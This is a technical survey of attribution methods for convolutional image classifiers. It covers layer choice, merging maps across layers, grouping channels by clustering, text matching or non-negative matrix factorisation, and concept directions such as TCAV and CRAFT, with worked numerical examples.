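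One reason to attribute to a layer slightly before the last is that it can have finer spatial resolution. GoogLeNet's final feature map has a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Zhou and colleagues removed the network's last few layers to get a 14 × 14 grid, then added one new convolutional layer and retrained the network. The error rate for locating objects, allowing five guesses at the class, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the new network classified images less accurately. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the finer grid, although the added layer and the retraining could also have affected it.

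Some evidence suggests that maps computed at deeper layers depend more on what the network learned. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, compared maps for real images with maps for random noise, using both a trained ResNet-18 and an untrained network. With activation times gradient, the difference between real images and noise was about the same for both networks in early layers, but not in deeper ones. With Grad-CAM, the networks differed only in the very deep layers.

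Plain gradients distinguished the two networks even in early layers. This suggests that activation times gradient is weak there because it multiplies the gradient by the activations, which still resemble the image. The experiment explained the network's final representation rather than its class scores, so it is only indirect evidence about classification.

One can check a candidate layer by summing gradient times activation over the whole tensor and comparing the total with $F(a) - F(0)$. A large gap means the gradient at the image is a poor guide to how $F$ changes between zero and the actual activations. A small gap is less informative, because errors in individual contributions can cancel out.

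### Merging maps from several layers

Some researchers avoid choosing a single layer by combining several. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020) introduced one such method, SISE, in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*. They used the last layer of each block of convolutions because information in a ResNet can skip over an individual layer but has to pass through the points where the resolution changes. Other researchers had already found that removing a single layer from a ResNet did serious damage only at those points.

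In each chosen layer, SISE keeps the channels with a positive average gradient. It enlarges each of these feature maps to the size of the image and scales its values to lie between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the image by this mask and runs the network again. The layer's map at pixel $p$ is an average over the masks $m$:

$$V(p) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[f(x \odot m)\,\frac{m(p)}{\sum_q m(q)}\right]$$

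Here $x \odot m$ is the masked image and $f$ is the network's confidence in the class. A mask counts for more if that confidence stays high on the masked image, and dividing by the mask's total favours small, precise masks.

SISE then merges the layers' maps from shallow to deep. At each step it adds two neighbouring maps and deletes everything outside the bright region of the deeper one. The final map can therefore show evidence only where the deepest map is bright, so evidence that appears only in an early layer's map is lost. The shallower maps mostly sharpen the outlines.

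Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested SISE on a ResNet-50 using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects. They measured how much of each map's intensity fell on the object, and how far the network's confidence dropped when they gave it only the top 15% of pixels.

| Method | Intensity on the object | Drop in confidence (lower is better) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (pixels) | 40.6% | 66.1% | 0.52 s |
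| Grad-CAM | 60.1% | 35.8% | 0.02 s |
| Score-CAM | 35.6% | 35.4% | 18.17 s |
| SISE | 66.1% | 30.9% | 9.21 s |

The closest comparison is Score-CAM, which also uses feature maps as masks but takes them only from the last convolutional layer. SISE did better on both measures, but it also discards channels with negative gradients and adjusts for mask size, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from merging layers. Using only the channels with the largest gradients cut SISE's running time to 0.65 seconds, with 65.8% of the intensity still on the object.

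Before merging layers, a method has to reduce each layer's channels to one map. Bertolini and colleagues point out that taking the mean allows positive and negative contributions to cancel. Contributions of −1, 1, 0 and 0 have the same mean as four zeros. They consider two alternatives, the mean of the absolute values and the variance across channels. The choice can change which part of the image looks most important, as the contributions from the earlier Labrador example show:

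| Position | Ear, snout and grass contributions | Mean | Mean absolute value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3, 0, −1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Right | 0, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean ranks the right side higher, while the other two rank the left side higher. Both alternatives count evidence against the class as evidence for it, and neither adds up to the score. Variance also measures disagreement among channels, so a position where every channel contributed 3 would have zero variance and vanish from the map.

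Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023), in *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, applied these ideas to microscope slides of rat livers from drug safety studies. They trained a classifier to detect necrosis, or dead tissue, using only a label for each whole slide. The classifier divided a slide into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels, scored each tile using a ResNet-50, and took the highest score as the slide's score. To explain a tile, the researchers computed activation times gradient at every fifth convolutional layer, reduced each layer's result to one map, enlarged the maps and added them.

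Pathologists had outlined the necrosis on some of the test slides. On average, 40–50% of the highlighted area fell inside their outlines. The mean, the mean absolute value and the variance gave almost identical results. With a random map, the percentage would match the share of the tile that the outlines cover, so 40–50% is hard to judge without knowing that share. When the researchers highlighted only the top 5% of pixels, the highlights touched an outlined area in more than 90% of tiles. This test is easy to pass because only one of the about 13,000 highlighted pixels in a tile has to fall inside an outline.

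The maps were fairly stable. When two tiles overlapped, the researchers compared the top 10% of pixels in each map, counting only those in the shared region. The area highlighted in both maps was typically 40–50% of the area highlighted in at least one, compared with about 5% for random maps.

The study doesn't show that merging layers helped, because the researchers didn't compare the merged maps with a map from one layer or from the pixels. The merged maps also include early layers, where the 2022 experiment found activation times gradient to be potentially misleading.

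The maps often followed the border between healthy and dead tissue, which suggests that the classifier had learned to detect a change in the tissue instead of the full appearance of necrosis. Detecting this change would be enough to label a slide correctly, and would explain why much of the highlighted area fell outside the pathologists' outlines. The researchers describe the change as a shift in colour, texture and cell structure. The merged map can't show which of these the classifier relied on, because it combines the channels that might have distinguished them.

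## How to group channels and keep a separate map for each group

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that a person would need hours just to go through the many channels in a layer that have small effects on the output.

A single map is quick to read, but it can hide whether a classifier is using an object's shape or its colour. In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two linear classifiers on a frozen network's features, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red objects from blue ones. The two classifiers had nearly identical Grad-CAM maps for the same picture, because both relied on evidence from the object.

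A compromise is to sort the channels into perhaps five or ten groups and keep a map for each.

### Why the group maps add up

In the Labrador example, the group maps added up to the single map. The same is true of any grouping that puts every channel in exactly one group, since at each position

$$\sum_{g}\sum_{k \in g} R_{ijk} = \sum_{k=1}^{c} R_{ijk}$$

Each channel appears once on both sides. If the attribution method is complete, the values in all the group maps sum to $F(a) - F(0)$. Otherwise, their total is off by the same amount as the total of the original channel attributions.

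For example, a linear classifier might score an image for "dog" using four channels at four positions. The first two channels detect parts of dogs, and the other two detect parts of cats. A channel's contribution at a position is its activation times its weight.

| Channel | Weight | Activations at the four positions | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dog part) | 2 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
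| 2 (dog part) | 1 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 (cat part) | −1 | 0, 0, 4, 1 | 0, 0, −4, −1 |
| 4 (cat part) | −2 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | −6, 0, 0, 0 |

Different groupings of these contributions give different maps:

| Grouping | Maps | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| All channels together | (0, 2, −4, −1) | −3 |
| Dog channels and cat channels | (6, 2, 0, 0) and (−6, 0, −4, −1) | 8 − 11 = −3 |
| Channels 1 and 4, channels 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, −4, −1) | 0 − 3 = −3 |

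The single map has a zero at the first position, which wrongly suggests that nothing there mattered. The dog and cat maps show the strongest evidence in the image at that position, 6 for "dog" and 6 against it. Grouping channel 1 with channel 4 hides this conflict again, although the total is still −3. Completeness holds for all 15 ways to divide four channels into groups, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

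The sum of the absolute values in the maps shows how much has cancelled out. It is 19 for the four separate channels and for the dog and cat maps, but 7 for the other two groupings. Merging groups can lower this sum but never raise it. A high sum doesn't make the groups meaningful, however. In a linear classifier, grouping channels by the sign of their weights would always preserve the full sum, but a map of everything in favour of "dog" wouldn't separate ears from snouts.

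*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) extends this additivity to groups in several layers. It defines a walk as a route through the network with one neuron per layer. A group's relevance is the summed relevance of all walks that pass through it, and the relevance of all walks in the network sums to 1. The framework covers methods such as LRP that preserve total relevance from layer to layer. It can also give the share of a group's relevance that passes through a group in an earlier layer, which helps explain what the later group responded to.

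Scaling the shares to sum to 1 makes layers comparable, but it reverses the signs when the original total is negative. In the example, dividing by the total of −3 gives the dog group −2.67 and the cat group 3.67. A positive share then means that a group pushed the score in the same direction as the overall change, which here was against "dog".

### Clustering channels by where they respond

One way to group channels is by the similarity of their feature maps. *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) does this with either of two algorithms. One is k-means, which randomly divides the channels into a chosen number of clusters and averages the feature maps in each. It then moves every channel to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until no channel moves.

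The other algorithm, spectral clustering, treats the channels as nodes in a graph and links those with similar maps. It computes the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links and uses a few of them as coordinates, which places strongly linked channels close together. It then clusters the channels by these coordinates, which are far fewer than the positions in a feature map.

He, Pan and Yao (2025), in *CF-CAM*, use DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and doesn't need to know their number in advance. They first set aside the quarter of channels with the largest overall activation, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. For the rest, the procedure is:

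1. Compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of feature maps, and set a radius at the 10th percentile of these distances.
2. Mark a channel as a core channel if enough channels lie within that radius. The threshold is 1% of the channels, rounded up, or 2 if that is larger.
3. Join core channels that lie within the radius of each other, and add the other channels within reach of them.
4. Discard the channels that remain, treating them as noise.

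All these algorithms can make the mistake from the example. Channels 1 and 4 detect different animals and have opposite effects on the score, but their activation maps are identical. An algorithm that groups similar maps will put them together because the distance between their maps is zero. This could easily happen in a photograph where one animal's head activates both dog and cat detectors.

Clustering the contributions instead would avoid this, since (6, 0, 0, 0) and (−6, 0, 0, 0) are far apart. Comparing activations across many photographs would also avoid it, because most photographs would activate only one of the two channels. The two dog channels respond in different places, so neither method would necessarily group them together. Forming a "dog" group requires some information about what the channels mean.

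### Matching channels to descriptions

Zhao and colleagues get this information from CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, where a photograph lies close to a description that fits it. Their method, TextCAM, forms groups in five steps:

1. For each channel, find the 100 images with the highest average activation and the 100 with the lowest.
2. Encode these images with CLIP and use linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates the high images from the low ones. This direction represents the channel's meaning.
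3. For the image to be explained, multiply each channel's direction by its average activation and its class weight, which can come from Grad-CAM. Add up the results.
4. Choose a few phrases, five by default, whose CLIP vectors together approximate that sum, with a penalty for phrases that mean nearly the same thing.
5. Assign every channel to one of the phrases.

For the last step, let $e_g$ be the vector of phrase $g$, $n_g$ the number of channels assigned to it, and $\mu_g$ the average of their weighted vectors. The assignment tries to minimise

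$$J = \sum_g n_g\,\lVert \mu_g - e_g \rVert^2$$

It starts by assigning each channel to the nearest phrase, then moves channels one at a time to other phrases whenever a move lowers $J$. Each phrase's map is the sum of its channels' activations, each multiplied by that channel's class weight. Since each channel belongs to exactly one phrase, these maps add up to the original class activation map.

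The formula measures only how well a group's average fits its phrase, so channels with different meanings could average out to "feathered" even if none of them detects feathers. A negative weight reverses the vector of any channel that counts against the class. When the method explains "dog", a cat channel therefore points away from cats and might end up with a phrase that describes the dog. Every channel also has to go to one of the phrases in the chosen vocabulary, even if none of them fits.

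In the test with cubes and balls, the top word was correct for all 100 images per classifier. It matched the shape for the shape classifier and the colour for the colour classifier, even with yellow cylinders in the scene as a distraction. This is good evidence that the method chooses the right words, but not that it forms the right groups, because the test didn't score the separate maps. Zhao and colleagues only show examples of these maps, such as an egret with separate maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked".

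Their display also hides evidence, because it sets negative values to zero and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. In the four-channel example, the dog map would become (1, 0.33, 0, 0) and the cat map would be blank, although the cat channels determined the score. Rescaling also makes weak and strong groups look equally strong. Using one colour scale for all the maps, with different colours for positive and negative values, would avoid both problems.

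### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Clustering and text matching put each channel in one group. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) lets a channel belong partly to several groups, which suits one that responds to both ears and fur. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applied NMF to the activations of trained image classifiers.

They flatten the activation tensor into a matrix $M$ with one row per position and one column per channel, then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

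$$M \approx UV, \qquad a_{ijk} \approx \sum_g u_{ijg}\,v_{gk}$$

Each row of $V$ defines a group by giving the weight of every channel in it. Each column of $U$ gives the strength of one group at every position, and reshaping it into a grid produces a heatmap. The algorithm chooses the entries of $U$ and $V$, which must all be zero or positive, to minimise the sum of squared differences between $M$ and $UV$.

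A common procedure starts from random positive numbers and alternates two updates, with multiplication and division applied entry by entry:

$$U \leftarrow U \odot \frac{MV^{\top}}{UVV^{\top}}, \qquad V \leftarrow V \odot \frac{U^{\top}M}{U^{\top}UV}$$

Multiplying by these ratios can't make an entry negative. Collins and colleagues factorised the activations of more than 6,000 images at once on a graphics processor. With five groups, this took less than a millisecond per image.

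Principal component analysis approximates the same matrix at least as closely with the same number of components, but allows negative weights. A position might then be "three parts animal minus two parts background", and when much of a component cancels, its meaning is hard to identify. With NMF, groups can only add to each other, which works because a ReLU leaves no negative activations. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues also chose NMF because its groups seemed more independent and meaningful to them, though they describe the activations less efficiently.

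NMF does not use spatial position, so shuffling the rows of $M$ would shuffle the heatmaps in the same way and leave the groups unchanged. If a heatmap forms a patch over an animal's head, that is because neighbouring positions had similar activations.

### From a group's strength to its contribution

The heatmaps in $U$ show where a group responded, but not whether it affected the score. To find that out, Olah and colleagues take the dot product of the group's activations and the gradient. Let $d_{ijk}$ be the derivative of the score with respect to $a_{ijk}$. A group's contribution at one position is then

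$$R_{ijg} = u_{ijg}\sum_k v_{gk}\,d_{ijk}$$

For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, $d_{ijk}$ is instead the average derivative along the path. Summing the contributions over all positions gives one number for the group.

Since $UV$ only approximates the activations, these contributions don't quite add up to the single map. If $e_{ijk}$ is the part of an activation that the groups don't reproduce, then

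$$\sum_k a_{ijk}\,d_{ijk} = \sum_g R_{ijg} + \sum_k e_{ijk}\,d_{ijk}$$

The last term is the residual, which an interface can show as an extra map so that the maps again sum to the total attribution. The residual may matter even if the approximation is close, because NMF minimises errors in the activations without using the gradient. A weak activation with a large derivative can contribute a lot to the score and still be left in the residual.

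In the four-channel example, the best factorisation with two groups combines channels 1 and 4 in one group, puts channel 3 in the other, and leaves out channel 2 because its activation is the smallest. The group maps are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −4, −1), and the residual is (0, 2, 0, 0), so the only visible evidence for "dog" is in the residual. A third group would make the factorisation exact, but channels 1 and 4 would still cancel out, because NMF prevents cancellation between activations but not between their effects on the score.

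### Factorising attributions

Olah and colleagues suggest choosing what to factorise based on what the explanation is for. Factorising the activations gives groups that show what the network detected, while factorising the gradient gives groups that show what would change its answer. To explain what caused the current answer, they suggest factorising the attributions, so that a background detector that is strongly active but has no effect on the score doesn't take up a group.

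Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow. One solution is to split them into a positive part, $R^{+} = \max(R, 0)$, and a negative part, $R^{-} = \max(-R, 0)$. The two parts can go into the matrix as separate rows or as separate columns.

With separate rows, each position appears twice, once for evidence in favour of the class and once for evidence against it. Each group has one set of channel weights and two heatmaps, and its contribution is the positive heatmap minus the negative one. In the example, channel 1 now appears only in the positive rows and channel 4 only in the negative rows, so nothing favours grouping them. With two groups, the best factorisation puts each of these channels in its own group, with the maps (6, 0, 0, 0) and (−6, 0, 0, 0). The conflict between channels 1 and 4 is visible in these maps, but the other two channels are now in the residual.

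With separate columns for positive and negative parts, each channel appears twice. The positive part of channel 1 and the negative part of channel 4 have the same pattern across positions, so NMF puts them in one group, and their contributions cancel when added. This helps find evidence that occurs together, but the maps should show the positive and negative parts separately.

### Groups for one image or for many

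*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes its groups separately for each image. This makes good use of a small number of groups, since none has to describe objects that aren't in the image. But even two photographs of the same dog would get different groups, and group 3 in one would have no particular connection to group 3 in the other. Olah and colleagues warn against reusing one image's groups on another.

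Collins and colleagues instead stack the positions of several images into one tall matrix, so all the images share the same groups and the heatmap for "legs" can mark the legs in each of them. They found recognisable parts in sets as small as five images, and in scenes such as the Taj Mahal, which wasn't among the classes the network had learned. But their maps don't depend on any class score, and a single group may mark the background instead of the object.

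Groups found by factorising a larger data set can be applied to images outside it. The group weights $V$ stay fixed, and the algorithm solves only for the new image's strengths $U$. *CRAFT* (2022) does this with non-negative least squares. Checking the residual is more important here, because a new image may contain something that none of the groups describes.

Bajger, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations*, used fixed groups to study a VGG-16 trained to detect prostate cancer in microscope slides. They factorised the last convolutional layer (512 channels on a 32 × 32 grid) using 37,332 tiles from 24 slides, then applied the groups to all 87 slides in their data set.

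A pathologist looked at the version with six groups and recognised tissue structures in them. One group marked chains of densely packed nuclei, and another marked small round holes and was very sensitive to the tiny glandular openings found in carcinoma. Another marked the edges of the tissue. Some groups overlapped, and the pathologist described the fifth as similar to the second.

These groups came from activations, so the researchers still had to relate them to the network's predictions. They summed each group's strength over a tile and trained a logistic regression on these sums to predict whether the network would report cancer. The regression matched the network on 98.4% of tiles, compared with roughly 84% for always predicting "no cancer", an estimate based on the share of healthy tiles. The three groups with positive coefficients were the dense nuclei, the small holes and the group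 resembling the dense nuclei.

This shows that the groups contain information about the answer, but not how much each group contributed to it. The network takes each channel's maximum over all positions before one final linear layer, so only a channel's strongest position affects the score. The group heatmaps, however, colour large areas of tissue. Multiplying the groups by the gradient would have shown which coloured positions affected the score.

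Bajger and colleagues compared the groups with Grad-CAM. In tiles classified as cancerous, the correlation with the Grad-CAM map was 0.85 for the strength of the dense-nuclei group, 0.64 for the small-holes group and 0.56 for the third cancer-related group. Grad-CAM therefore combined at least two structures that a pathologist would want to tell apart.

### Factorising a separate map for each neuron

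*Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) starts from pixel maps instead of a layer's activations. It uses concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that follows only the relevance passing through one chosen neuron, by which the paper means a whole channel. Each neuron therefore gets its own map of the pixels that contributed to the output through that neuron. A ResNet-34 produces about 8,000 of these maps for one photograph.

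The method keeps the 300 maps with the most relevance and flattens each into a row of a matrix. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) reduces these to 10 maps, each representing a pattern of pixels that many neurons share. Because the rows come from different layers, a group can include both an early texture detector and a late wing detector.

To match the groups across photographs, the researchers measure how similar each of the 10 maps is to every neuron's map. A white wing patch's map should resemble the same neurons' maps whether the patch is on the left or the right of the photograph. The researchers then cluster these lists of similarities with DBSCAN, and find at most seven clusters per bird species.

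The team outlined the features that experts use to identify five species, such as a yellow belly or black stripes on the head. For each feature, they measured how much its outline overlapped with the best-matching map. The 10 combined maps matched the outlines almost as well as the original 300, and clearly better than the maps of the 10 most relevant neurons, several of which marked the same feature. This is a good reason to group channels rather than show only the most important ones.

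The maps no longer add up to the score, because the method drops most neurons at the start, approximates the rest, and can count relevance twice when it passes from an early layer through a later one. NMF also clusters by the location of the evidence here, so it can merge two features that lie close together. For the white-crowned sparrow, one cluster combined the orange beak with the black stripes on the crown.

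### Methods that merge the groups again

Several methods with "group" or "cluster" in their names use groups to save time or reduce noise, then add them together into a single heatmap. *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) divides the layer into blocks of neighbouring channels without trying to find related ones. The order of channels in a trained network is arbitrary, so neighbouring channels need not be related.

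For each block, Group-CAM sums the channels using their Grad-CAM weights, removes negative and weak values, and enlarges the result into a mask. It blurs the image outside the mask and records how much higher the class score is than for a completely blurred image. The final map is the sum of the masks, weighted by these increases. With 32 groups, this took 0.09 seconds per image, compared with 2.46 seconds for Score-CAM, which runs the network once for every channel.

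Feng and colleagues also make a mask for each cluster from its average feature map. They keep only the masks with the highest and lowest class scores, and subtract a multiple of the lowest-scoring mask from a multiple of the highest-scoring one. The lowest-scoring mask may just cover an empty part of the image, so it need not contain evidence against the class.

One of their examples shows why it would be worth keeping the maps separate. For a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey, the highest-scoring mask covered the forehead and the lowest-scoring one covered the face. The researchers suggest that the dark face made the animal look like a langur. The merged heatmap marks the forehead but doesn't show that the face was a problem.

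In CF-CAM, He and colleagues smooth the gradients within each cluster, average them over positions, and turn the results into channel weights with a softmax. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a channel that lowered the score now adds to the map. In the four-channel example, applying a softmax to the weights 2, 1, −1 and −2 gives a map of about (2.13, 0.51, 0.14, 0.03), where the brightest position is the first, even though its contributions cancelled exactly under the original weights.

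| Method | How it forms groups | Maps per image | Do the maps add up to the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | NMF on one image's activations | One per group | Yes, with the residual and a complete attribution method |
| Collins and colleagues, Bajger and colleagues | NMF on activations from many images | One per group | No, they show strength, not contribution |
| Zhao and colleagues | Text descriptions | One per phrase | Yes for a linear $F$ and suitable weights, apart from the bias and before rescaling |
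| Kondapaneni and colleagues | NMF on neurons' pixel maps | 10 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Blocks of neighbouring channels | 1 | No |
| Feng and colleagues | K-means or spectral clustering | 1 | No |
| He and colleagues | DBSCAN | 1 | No |

The merged methods often do well in tests that hide or reveal parts of the image, but this is weak evidence that their groups are meaningful. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly the class score rose as they revealed the brightest pixels and fell as they blurred them. Their combined measure improved from 50.51 with one group to 54.17 with 32, even though the groups were arbitrary.

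The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference in CF-CAM either. Using a tuberculosis classifier, He and colleagues measured how much the model's confidence fell when it saw only the highlighted part of a chest X-ray. The average drop was 26.47% with DBSCAN and between 27.06% and 27.13% with three other algorithms. But the paper also reports 26.97% for the same method with DBSCAN, so DBSCAN's advantage is about as large as the gap between its own two figures. Setting aside the most active channels mattered much more. Without that step, the drop was 33.19%.

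### How many groups?

Putting all the channels in one group reproduces the single map, while giving each channel its own group produces hundreds or thousands of maps. The best number of groups between these extremes depends on what the groups are for.

When the groups are only used to build one heatmap, more groups usually give better results until they require too much computation. Group-CAM's combined score rose by 2.56 points between one and four groups, but by only 0.39 points between 32 and 256. Zhang and colleagues chose 32 because each group requires another run of the network. The effect of adding groups is less predictable in Cluster-CAM. Feng and colleagues tried two to eight clusters and found that the heatmaps changed noticeably and that no single number worked best for every image.

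When people have to read the maps, using more groups can separate parts that fewer would combine. In Collins and colleagues' photographs of a gymnast, one group covered most of her body, two separated her midsection from her limbs, three distinguished her arms from her legs, and a fourth marked the beam. The pathologist who examined the prostate slides also saw finer divisions as the number of groups increased from four to six to eight.

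Such a neat hierarchy isn't guaranteed, because NMF starts from scratch for each number of groups. Adding one group can change all the others, so a part that was easy to recognise with five groups may be harder to find with six.

More groups can also split one feature across several maps. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried between 3 and 250 groups on their bird photographs. For most species, the overlap with the experts' features improved up to about 25 groups and then declined. They still chose 10 groups because they doubted people could take in many more maps at once.

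For a particular image, the size of the residual can show whether there are too few groups. Its absolute values are more informative than its total, because positive and negative errors can cancel out in the total. For groups that don't share channels, a similar check is to split a group in two. If this greatly increases the sum of the absolute values in the maps, positive and negative contributions were cancelling out in the original group.

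## The case for learned directions instead of channels

A channel group has a clear meaning only if its channels do. If a polysemantic channel that responds to both cats and cars is put in an animal group, the group will also respond to cars. Recognising a single concept can also take many channels, none of which detects it reliably alone. Both problems are reasons to attribute to learned directions, which are weighted combinations of channels.

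### How many channels a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured this with BRODEN, a set of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts such as colours, materials and object parts. They ran the images through AlexNet and tried to outline each concept in two ways. One used the single channel that matched the concept best. The other learned a weight $w_k$ for every channel in the layer:

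$$M_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[a_{ijk} > T_k]\Big)$$

Here $T_k$ is a threshold that channel $k$ exceeds at 0.5% of positions, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The outline encloses the positions where $M_{ij}$ is above ½.

The learned weights did at least as well as the best channel for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. This alone proves little, because a weighted combination can always match the best channel by setting the other weights to zero. When the learned weights did worse, the concept usually had few training images or covered less than 1% of the picture.

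Fong and Vedaldi tested how many channels each concept needs by keeping only the channels with the largest weights and retraining the combination. In the fifth layer, concepts were outlined best with about 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The 8 may be too low, because training became less stable as they added channels. For detecting only whether an image contained the concept, results in most categories stopped improving at around 50 channels.

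Channels also matched several concepts at once. In the outlining task, the average first-layer channel was the best match for close to 11 concepts, and about 15% of channels in that layer were the best match for at least 20. A channel can match several concepts without being polysemantic. One channel in the fifth layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detected the torso of a farm animal.

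These results show that combinations of channels carry more information about a concept than single channels do, but not that AlexNet uses those combinations to classify images.

### What goes wrong inside a group

Suppose channel 1 responds to both floppy ears and car wheels, channel 2 only to ears, and channel 3 only to wheels. In a photograph with a dog on the left and a car on the right, the three activations are (2, 2, 0) on the left and (2, 0, 2) on the right. The score for "Labrador retriever" weights the channels by 1, 2 and −3, so the left side contributes 6 and the right side −4.

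| Division | Ear map (left, right) | Wheel map (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 grouped with channel 2 | 6, 2 | 0, −6 |
| Channel 1 grouped with channel 3 | 4, 0 | 2, −4 |
| Ear and wheel directions | 6, 0 | 0, −4 |

If channel 1 joins the ear group, the ear map shows support for "Labrador" at the car's wheel. If it joins the wheel group, the wheel map shows support at the dog's ear. The last row instead divides the activations between an ear direction (1, 1, 0) and a wheel direction (1, 0, 1), each with a strength of 2 where its object appears. The maps total 2 in every row, so we can't use completeness to choose among the rows.

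Using a large group of channels can hide the fact that each one responds to more than one thing. If 20 channels all respond to ears and each also responds to something different, ears will dominate the sum in most photographs that contain them. In a photograph without ears, the map will show whatever mixture of those other things is present.

One explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has channels, so features have to share channels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simpler possibility, in which a layer has no more features than channels and the feature directions are at right angles to each other, but they don't line up with the channels. According to the same review, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network. Finding interpretable directions doesn't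 settle the question either, because the same methods can find them without superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

How the features relate to the channels affects which method to use. A new set of perpendicular axes can separate features that are only rotated relative to the channels, but if there are more features than channels, their directions can't all be perpendicular.

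### How to attribute a score to a direction

The formula for NMF groups works for any direction. It multiplies the direction's strength at a position by the derivative of the score along that direction. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes concept-based explanations in general as learning a dictionary of directions, then attributing the output to them. NMF groups are already directions with non-negative weights, and in the example NMF would recover the ear and wheel directions exactly.

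The harder part is deciding how strong a direction is. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the obvious choice is the projection $a \cdot v$, where $a$ now stands for the activations at one position. With $d$ for the derivatives at that position, the attribution splits into

$$a \cdot d = (a \cdot v)(v \cdot d) + a_\perp \cdot d_\perp$$

where $\perp$ marks the part at right angles to $v$. The last term remains unassigned.

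Projection can give misleading results when directions overlap. At the wheel, where there is no ear, projecting the activations (2, 0, 2) onto the ear direction gives the ear a contribution of 3 and leaves −7 unassigned, because both directions use channel 1. Projecting onto each direction separately gives contributions that sum to 3 over the whole image, when the true total is 2. A method can avoid this by making its directions perpendicular, or by solving for all the strengths together, as NMF does.

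### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose the concept. Their method, TCAV, has five steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. As few as 30 concept pictures may be enough.
2. Record the layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
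3. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image of a class, compute the derivative of the class score along this vector, $S = \nabla F(a) \cdot v$.
5. Report the share of images for which $S$ is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

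A TCAV score describes what would happen if the image had slightly more of the concept, whether or not the concept is there, so it is not an attribution. In the example, the derivative along the ear direction is about 2.1 at both the ear and the wheel. The score also counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Multiplying $S$ by the projection $a \cdot v$ would give an attribution, but would still leave the unassigned remainder described above.

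Another obstacle to drawing a map is that, for convolutional networks, TCAV flattens the whole activation tensor before training the classifier. The classifier then has to fit a separate weight for every channel at every position, perhaps from only 30 pictures of the concept. Fong and Vedaldi's classifier for detecting whether a concept is present avoids this by first averaging each channel over its positions.

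The vector can also pick up things that often accompany the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. To make finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues suggest training a vector to separate related concepts, such as stripes from dots and meshes. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has chosen, so it can't discover new ones.

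### CRAFT

*CRAFT* finds concepts without labelled examples. It collects images that the network assigns to one class, cuts crops from them and averages each channel over each crop. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to find 25 directions in these averages.

Late layers tend to merge the different features of a class, because the final classifier only needs to tell classes apart. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and runs NMF again on their activations at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, and the user can repeat the step.

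To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number $M_g$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the rest of the network to get a score $Y$. The importance of concept $g$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_g = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim g}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_g}(Y \mid M_{\sim g})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim g}$ stands for the random numbers of all concepts other than $g$. The numerator is the average variance that $M_g$ causes when the others stay fixed. Unlike a derivative, it accounts for large changes and interactions between concepts.

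The indices rank concepts but don't divide the score among them. If the score is the product of an ear strength and a snout strength, both initially 1, each concept gets an index of 4/7, and the two add up to 8/7. An index can't be negative, so a concept that lowers the score may get the same index as one that raises it. The residual has no effect on the indices, because $Y$ comes from the rebuilt activations.

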